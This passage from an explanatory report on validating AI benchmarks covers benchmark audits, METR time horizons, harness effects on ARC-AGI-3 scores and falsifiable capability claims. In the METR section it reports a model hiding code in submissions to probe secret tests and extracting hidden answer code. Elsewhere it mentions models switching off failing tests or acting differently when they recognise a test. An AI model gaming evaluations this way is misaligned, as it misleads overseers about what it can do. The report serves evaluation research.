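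Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the step to textbook algebra is reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That is doubtful, since the competition is for secondary-school pupils and its problems do not require university mathematics. The textbook claim is still much safer, mainly because anyone who doubts it can test the system on problems from the textbook.

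Their approach also borrows from Lissitz and Samuelsen, two educational researchers who objected in 2007 to treating every question of validity as one about constructs. If Olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, a teacher can use them for that purpose without knowing whether they measure reasoning or pattern recognition. This seems right for systems similar to those already tested. But a new training method that improved only Olympiad performance could make the predictions wrong, and without a theory of why the scores are related, nobody would anticipate it.

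### How benchmarks measure up

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark makers address these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

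For every paper, an expert answered a fixed list of questions about the ability under test, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first checked the result. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages involve a fair amount of judgement.

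Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The makers of 12.3% took all their questions from easily available data, and those of another 27.0% took some. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, but Bean and colleagues counted even fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design better captures users' intentions.

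Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which cover a benchmark from its design to the interpretation of its results. Benchmark makers should define the ability, including its limits and parts, and measure nothing else. If questions about common sense also require factual knowledge, for example, testers should measure that knowledge separately. The questions should also represent the whole range of tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Success on it would not predict success with larger numbers.

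Benchmark makers who reuse old data should report its weaknesses, and all benchmark makers should prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some questions secret. Bean and colleagues also recommend statistical comparisons between models and error analysis. If most errors come from misread formatting instructions, the benchmark is partly testing whether models can follow those instructions. Finally, they recommend justifying every step from the definition of the ability to the claim about it.

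Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and find it generally valid for grade-school mathematics. Its makers defined the task clearly and wrote new questions, but they did no error analysis. Models also do noticeably worse on fresh questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues are less comfortable about treating the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning".

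Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. This is not surprising given the number of checks, and Bean and colleagues do not expect any benchmark to satisfy every item. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and excludes tests that companies publish without peer review, so it cannot show whether those are better or worse.

### Should validation start from a theory or from a use?

The most ambitious of these demands is to say what the ability is. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that AI researchers should do this with nomological networks, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed. The main alternative he considers is the psychologist Samuel Messick's inferential account, which Michael Kane later refined. On this account, validating a test means gathering evidence for the assumptions that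 lead from a score to a particular interpretation or use.

Suppose a company wants to use scores on a reasoning benchmark to choose a model for filling in tax forms. An evaluator following Messick and Kane would list the assumptions behind this decision, for example that the benchmark's problems resemble the difficulties in the forms and that the model has not memorised the answers. The evaluator would then check each assumption and also consider how the model's mistakes would affect taxpayers.

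Freiesleben agrees that this avoids the awkward question of whether reasoning really exists inside a model. But he objects that it makes validity too broad, because ethics and practical consequences become part of the measurement, and that it gives little help in deciding what reasoning is. He would begin with the network, and for a first draft he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human mental abilities in which narrow tasks make up broad capabilities and a general factor explains why those capabilities correlate.

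The researcher then builds and checks a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and combines them into a weighted score for reasoning. The researcher compares this score with scores for other abilities across many models. The theory predicts that reasoning correlates with working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, and is largely independent of emotional intelligence. If the data don't fit these predictions, the researcher has to revise either the benchmarks or the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their makers are still learning how to validate them.

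A theory of human minds may not fit language models. Freiesleben admits this, citing studies suggesting that language models can do well at reasoning and badly at working memory. He still prefers to start with the human theory because people will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever researchers intend. That is a good reason to test whether the human pattern holds in language models before using the word, but a weaker reason to expect that it will.

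The two accounts conflict less than the comparison suggests. Kane also thought that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues use networks for those claims. The company with the tax forms doesn't need one because it can test the models on old forms and count the errors. Someone who claims that a model reasons like an expert can't test the claim that directly, and so typically needs a network.

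### Estimating abilities from many scores

A network makes statistical predictions, so researchers can try to test it against a large table of results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) does something close to this, using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of problem from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and questions about sports. Kearns is also the second author of the review by Bean and colleagues.

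Psychologists often explain such a table with a latent factor model:

B = LF + E

B is the table of scores, and F contains each test-taker's hidden abilities. L gives the weight of each ability in each kind of problem, and E is the error specific to one kind of problem, such as confusing wording. Computer scientists have tended instead to compress the scores into a few dimensions and use these to predict other results. This method has no separate term for error, so quirks of a particular test can end up in the estimated abilities.

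Kearns objects that both methods can mistake size for ability. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the strongest "ability" in the data may be little more than the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In his structured capabilities model, each ability depends on size and on something else:

ability of model j = w · log(nⱼ) + εⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of parameters, w is how strongly the ability grows with size, and εⱼ is what size does not explain. He also rescales the scores to allow for guessing. Apart from constants that shift and stretch the scale, a score x becomes log[(x − c) / (1 − x)], where c is the score from guessing. With two options, c is 0.5, so 75% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.4 and 95% about 2.2, which means small gains near the top count for more.

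The ordinary factor model found one dominant ability that explained 72% of the variation the problems had in common. In Kearns's model, the three largest abilities explained 41%, 36% and 14%, which looks more like a set of distinct skills. This difference seems to come from rescaling the scores, because rescaling without including size gave almost the same shares, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The three abilities in his full model also still correlate with size, though including size did improve the fit by two standard measures that penalise complexity.

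He also tested how well his model predicted scores. He withheld one kind of problem at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the withheld kind. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for the computer scientists' method and 3.561 for size alone. His model did better than the computer scientists' method on 12 of the 19 kinds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error between the two comes from a single kind of problem, so there is little evidence that his model predicts better in general.

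These results also make it harder to validate a benchmark through correlations. The average correlation between the 19 kinds of problem was 0.64, and still 0.48 after Kearns allowed for model size. Because almost everything is correlated, agreement between two reasoning tests is weak evidence that either measures reasoning. A more demanding check is whether a reasoning test correlates more strongly with other reasoning tests than with a sports quiz. Kearns studied open models from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, and the pattern may differ among the best current systems.

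### Two bug-fixing benchmarks under audit

Defining bug-fixing takes much less theory than defining reasoning, but the steps from definition to score still went wrong in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and keeping 500 that seemed fair. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

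The audit covered 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six software engineers reviewed every problem, and 82 of the problems (59.4%) were found to be seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as the function name "get_annotation", which the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out. One of these problems came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that repaired three faults in the same function. The description given to the models covers only one of the faults, but the tests check all three, so models that repaired exactly what they were asked to repair failed. Another 5.1% of the sample had miscellaneous flaws.

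OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes this point and notes that an estimate for all 500 problems would need a representative sample. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 (16.4%) are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

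The 82 flawed problems also suggest a rough ceiling of 83.6%, the score of a model that failed all of them and solved everything else. That is not far above the best score at the time. A model can pass some flawed problems by luck, but it can also pass them by remembering the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needed a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning shows that it knew of the setting from a later release. The six-point rise in the best score amounts to 30 problems, so this kind of memory could account for all of it, though OpenAI does not show that it did.

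Tests can also err in the model's favour. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for the same benchmark, which rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 fixes from 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. Stricter tests can also reject correct fixes. On first inspection, the researchers found that some of their new tests were tied to the official fix in 53 of the 500 problems, so they could fail a correct fix written differently. The researchers revised or removed these tests before producing the main result, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. The published scores are therefore too low for some problems and too high for others, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out.

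OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro followed in July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Neither group reviewed the 445 problems that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken problems could be higher.

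Scale AI, which made the benchmark, has since repaired it with another company, Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if every solution that follows the instructions passes and every other solution fails. By that standard, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in all. Of these 480 tasks, 212 had unstated requirements, contradictions, leaked answers or weak tests. That is 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams used somewhat different categories. The 66% is far higher because it also includes tasks with faults in the grading software or its environment, and a few with no clear defect.

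The instructions for one repaired task were to use a folder's name. Two systems did so and answered "Sample.app", but the tests required "Sample". In a discarded task, the tests checked only how a new storage feature handled errors, so a feature that never stored anything would have passed. The team checked each rewritten instruction by giving only the new text to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix. They kept the rewrite only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

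All the auditors had a commercial interest. OpenAI sells models that the benchmarks rank, and Scale AI was correcting its own product. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, a data company with a rival benchmark, found wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts it reviewed from SWE-bench Pro. The auditors are unlikely to all gain from the same answer, so their agreement that the original tests were often wrong is fairly convincing.

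Several claims still hold after the audits. A score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified shows that a system passed the tests on about four-fifths of its 500 problems. A large gap between two models' scores is some evidence that the higher-scoring model is better at this kind of work, provided neither had much more exposure to the answers than the other. A gap of two or three points near the top shows very little. The score does not show that a system can fix 80% of the bugs in a company's software, or that it cannot solve the remaining fifth of the benchmark problems.

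The repaired benchmark supports firmer claims. On its 642 tasks, Dan and colleagues report a score of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% interval of 98.4% to 99.8%, and 87.2% for the weakest of 11 systems. The team had looked for faulty tasks by examining the failures of two models, including Opus 5, which may have helped its score slightly. The result is good evidence that Opus 5 can carry out well-specified changes to the benchmark's 11 projects, but much weaker evidence of autonomy, because every task comes with written instructions on what to change.

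## Under what conditions does a test result hold?

Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on the repaired bug-fixing benchmark describes one version of the model, in one harness, working from written instructions. The result depends on two kinds of validity conditions. Soundness conditions must hold for the measurement to be correct for the system the testers used. For instance, if Opus 5's training data had included the official fixes, 99.4% would overstate its ability to fix new bugs even in the testers' own setup. Scope conditions set the range of cases that a sound result covers. Using a different harness gives a company no reason to doubt the 99.4%, but the company cannot assume that its own system would score the same.

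### What makes a measurement sound?

Contamination makes a score too high. Testers can look for it by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on those with scores on the published ones. Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It thinks testers have to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data.

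The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises on several other checks in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), including checks for cheating. Undetected cheating also makes a score too high. A model may search for the answers online, switch off a failing test or find a solution file that the testers left behind. Testers can cut off internet access, isolate the test computer and read the transcripts of what the model did. If there are too many transcripts to read, another language model can scan them, and people can check a sample of its verdicts.

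Poor elicitation usually makes a score too low, as do refusals that testers mistake for failures. But if testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on the same questions they report, the score will overstate how well the model does on new ones. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, tuning the prompts on a separate set, and leaving the final set untouched until tuning is done. As a rule of thumb, 20% to 30% of the questions go into the final set.

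A faulty grader can bias the score in either direction, as the audits of the bug-fixing benchmarks showed. Testers can address this by comparing the grader's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. The company hosting a model may serve a weakened version, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. This usually lowers the score, and testers can catch it by running a few questions first and comparing the results with the developer's published ones. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which could bias the score either way.

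A surprisingly high score is a reason to look for leaked answers, cheating and lenient graders, and a surprisingly low one is a reason to look for bad prompts, broken tasks and faulty hosting. But testers who examine only surprising results introduce a bias of their own, because they correct errors that led to unexpected results and miss those that led to expected ones.

### Where does a sound result apply?

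A score can be correct for the setting where it was measured and still be wrong for a setting that breaks one of its scope conditions. It overstates performance in the new setting if the test setting was more favourable, and understates it if the test setting was less favourable.

| Scope condition | How to check it | Usual error if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Record the exact version and the test date | Old results understate newer models |
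| Harness and tools | Repeat the test in the harness people will use | The score is too high for a weaker harness and too low for a better one |
| Budget | Raise the limit on time or computation and see whether the score still climbs | A tight limit understates what more spending would achieve |
| Number of attempts | Report success on a single try as well as on the best of several | The best of several overstates a single try |
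| Task distribution | Compare the test tasks with a sample of real ones | Tidy tasks overstate success on messy work |
| User | Observe the intended users working with the system | The model's own score overstates what its users achieve |

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon depends on nearly all of these conditions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express AI capabilities in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model takes. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

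METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat.

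To time its tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

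METR then chooses a harness for the model on a small development set and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. It fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon.

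To get the 80% horizon, set p(t) to 0.8. Then (t/h)^k must equal 1/4, which gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/k)

If k were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. In general, converting one horizon to the other requires knowing k. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 10.7, which corresponds to a k of about 0.58. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Their ratio is about 5.5, so k is about 0.81. If Opus 4.5 had kept its 50% horizon but had GPT-5's k, its 80% horizon would have been about 53 minutes, roughly twice the published figure. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but the model was hardly better for someone who needs an 80% success rate.

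METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 27 minutes is not an independent measurement of reliability. The same formula would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but METR does not publish this figure. Measuring it reliably would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the result considerably.

A 50% chance of success is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a two-hour task that it has failed may therefore help little.

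### How much does the horizon depend on the human times?

METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long experts need in their own jobs, because the people it hires are new to the project, as a new hire or freelancer would be. But leaving out failed human attempts can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failures raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times also widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The horizons' doubling time was more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

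The shape of the curve is also in some doubt. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises by a fixed amount each time the time humans need for it doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were scarcely harder for AI systems than two-minute tasks, but the assumption held fairly well outside that range. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 fall near the upper end of the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success rates could change them a lot.

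### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

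The way testers score cheating can change a model's success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard those four attempts.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. That seems the right choice for a customer, who has no use for a program that only fools the tests. But it probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success raises the horizon to over 270 hours, but this includes tasks the model may have been unable to do.

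Discarding the attempts that involved cheating resembles Harding and Sharadin's protocol, which ignores outputs that are not attempts at the task. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate is so uncertain because discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

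METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the published evaluation, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR believes that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have cheated less on a different test.

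### The ceiling of the suite

Even for a model that never cheats, METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. To locate the 50% point, testers need many tasks that the model completes about half the time, and the suite has too few of these for the strongest models. METR added this warning in May 2026, when it published its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the suite nearly saturated, meaning that its tasks were becoming too easy for the suite to measure further progress. A result above 16 hours is still good evidence that a model can do long tasks of this kind, but it is poor evidence that one such model is better than another.

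*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update of 20 November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

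Results from real work differ even more from the time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026 and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied with the type of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing code for running finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her own organisation, Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

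Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model. Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a newcomer to the project would take. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster, but that would not account for the whole gap. His comparison is a good reason to apply METR's horizons only to tidy, self-contained tasks, which is the scope METR itself gives them.

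### One model in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much a score can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs relative to a human baseline. For each level, this baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it in a test with about 500 members of the public.

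*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports results on unpublished games. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra writes visible notes and selects which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

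| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

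Memory seems to have mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that makes scores comparable because it is the same for every company's models. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. With the Provider Adapter, results depend partly on features that differ between companies, and ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

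OpenAI had argued for the other approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness it examined discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condensed the record instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its own products. People also remember why they made their last move, so the comparison with human players is arguably another reason to use the Provider Adapter.

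The right harness depends on the claim. The International Network advises testers to score all models the same way, but to allow different prompts and settings when they want to know the best a model can do. By that rule, the 99.9% score is better for judging whether Astra, as OpenAI supplies it, can solve these games efficiently. The Standard score is better for measuring how much Astra improves on a model that ARC Prize tested in the same harness.

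Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. OpenAI gave the 99.9% in its launch announcement, and many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Other harnesses can raise scores too. Strands Agents, which offers software for building harnesses, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but if it is correct, the official score is a poor guide to what Opus 5 can do in a better harness. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and the model built its own maze solvers and planning tools. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because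 the human players had no such help.

### When the user is part of the test

A model may do well alone and still fail to help the people who use it. In 2025, Andrew Bean and other researchers tested this with medical advice. About 1,300 UK adults read short scenarios written by doctors and had to say what the condition might be and what they would do about it. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

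When tested alone, the models identified the condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the models identified it in about 34% of cases, no better than the control group. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that these models help the public to diagnose themselves. All three models date from 2024, and a newer one might do better, for instance by asking more questions.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, argue that such a gap comes from assumptions that nobody has stated, rather than from badly designed benchmarks. They divide the 61 points between three assumptions:

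- Patients describe their symptoms as completely as doctors do (12 points).
- One question and one answer are enough, without any further conversation (19 points).
- If the model gives the right answer, the patient will reach the right conclusion (30 points).

Raman and colleagues call the first two "task assumptions", because testers can check them with records of real conversations. The last is an "outcome assumption", which depends on what people do with the advice, so testers have to run an experiment with people to check it. Raman and colleagues want benchmark makers to state all these assumptions on a "BenchmarkCard". Anyone who plans to use a model could compare the card with their own setting, test the task assumptions first, and then run a trial with users.

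The exact split may depend on the order in which the researchers change the conditions, because a conversation can make up for an incomplete description, for example when the model asks about a missing symptom. The study measured whether people could name the condition afterwards. Raman and colleagues also discuss the 30 points as if they showed whether patients follow the advice, but someone who names appendicitis correctly may still stay at home. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. None of this affects the main result that the models' scores did not predict how well their users would do.

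### What should a report of a test include?

A reader can only judge whether a result applies to their case if the testers report the conditions. ISED, writing as a member of the International Network, proposes that evaluators should at least give:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform;
- the method, including what the score measures and how the testers obtained it;
- the exact model or system and its settings;
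- the uncertainty in the result and the limits on how to interpret it;
- any conflict of interest.

ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 from another model does not show that the other model is better.

The International Network's own guide is more specific about settings. Evaluators should record the model version, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code, the prompt templates and the scoring rules. They should also report the reasoning effort, whether the model's safeguards were on, how many times they ran each question and how they combined the attempts. The guide also recommends keeping full logs, since an average cannot show that a model misread the instructions or cheated. A minimal description of Astra's best result would include the high reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter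 harness, the unpublished games and the $18,817 cost, as well as the 99.9%.

The guide covers only automated tests of models. It refers readers to other documents for tests of agents and studies of human users, although many of its practices also apply to agents. It does not explain how to interpret results.

Much of the International Network's guide, published in July, builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US standards agency's document on automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST presented the document as an initial public draft for voluntary use and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The guide still links to that draft. In one of the comments, *NIST benchmark reliability*, Princeton researchers urge NIST to make reliability a main objective of testing, because accuracy alone is not enough.

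Evaluators also have good reasons to keep some details secret. ISED advises them not to publish questions about making weapons, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, or test questions that could end up in training data. They can instead describe how they made and checked the questions, give a few artificial examples, and show the sensitive details only to trusted bodies. Outsiders must then take part of the result on trust, so it is more important that evaluators disclose who paid them and who approved the report.

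## What result would show that a capability claim is false?

A full report of a test lets readers judge whether the result applies to their case, but not whether the claimant would have accepted any other result as a failure. If a company says its system can fix software bugs and would not withdraw that claim whatever the result, the test could only have helped the company.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory differs from other theories by ruling something out, so that an observation could contradict it. One black swan refutes a claim about all cases, such as "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. The reverse is true of a claim that some case exists. One black swan proves "there is a black swan somewhere", but no search refutes it, because the bird may be wherever nobody has looked.

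### Which claims can a failure refute?

Testers who try 1,000 prompts without success have not refuted the claim "Some prompt exists that makes the model fix this bug", because there are far more prompts than anyone could try. The claim can be refuted once the claimant limits the search, for example to a week's work by a skilled engineer, with at most 50 prompts and 20 attempts with each. If all 1,000 attempts fail, the limited claim is false, although a separate claim that some other prompt works could still be true.

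"No AI system can fix this bug" is a claim about all systems, so one success refutes it if the fix works, nobody supplied the answer, and the system is of the kind the claim covers. Popper required a refuting effect to be one that other people could reproduce, so he would not have accepted a single odd report. Other people can check a bug fix by running the repaired program again, even if the system would never produce the same fix twice.

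Claims about rates are harder to falsify. A system that fixes 80% of bugs in the long run could fail 200 times in a row through bad luck, so no result strictly contradicts the 80%. Popper argued that scientists therefore have to adopt a rule for when a result is improbable enough to count as a refutation. A confidence interval can supply this rule, and its confidence level determines roughly how often the rule will reject a true claim.

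| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| It fixed this bug once | The recorded fix does not work, or a person wrote it |
| Some prompt makes it fix this bug | None, until the claimant limits the prompts, attempts and budget |
| It fixes at least 80% of such bugs | The whole interval for its success rate is below 80% |
| It fixes bugs as well as professionals | It trails professionals on the same bugs, and the whole interval for the gap is larger than the claimant allowed |
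| It saves programmers at least 20% of their time | In a randomised trial, the whole interval for the saving is below 20% |
| No system can fix this bug | One sound success |

### The bug-fixing claim in numbers

Suppose a company claims that its system fixes at least 80% of the bugs in some task family. Testers draw 200 independent tasks at random from the family and give the system one attempt at each. They agree beforehand to compute a 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which works well for proportions. If p is the share of tasks solved, n the number of tasks and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

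[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With 172 successes, p is 0.86 and the formula gives (0.8696 ± 0.0490) / 1.0192, or 80.5% to 90.1%. The whole interval is above 80%, so the result supports the claim. With 171 successes, the lower end drops to 79.95%, so the result no longer supports the claim. A result of 148 successes refutes the claim, because the whole interval, 67.5% to 79.6%, is below 80%. With 149 successes, the upper end rises to 80.04%, so the claim is not refuted.

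These limits can be calculated directly, because the interval excludes 80% exactly when p is more than 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n) away from 0.8. That distance is 5.5 percentage points for 200 tasks and 11.1 for 50.

| Tasks | Supports the claim | Undecided | Refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 or more | 35 to 45 | 34 or fewer |
| 200 | 172 or more | 149 to 171 | 148 or fewer |
| 800 | 663 or more | 618 to 662 | 617 or fewer |

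A result of 160 successes out of 200 is exactly 80%, but it leaves the claim undecided because the interval runs from 74% to 85%. The system could easily be somewhat worse or somewhat better than the company says. If the testers had to either accept or reject the claim, and rejected any score below 160, they would reject a system with a true rate of exactly 80% about 46% of the time. Under the three-way rule, they would reject it about 2% of the time.

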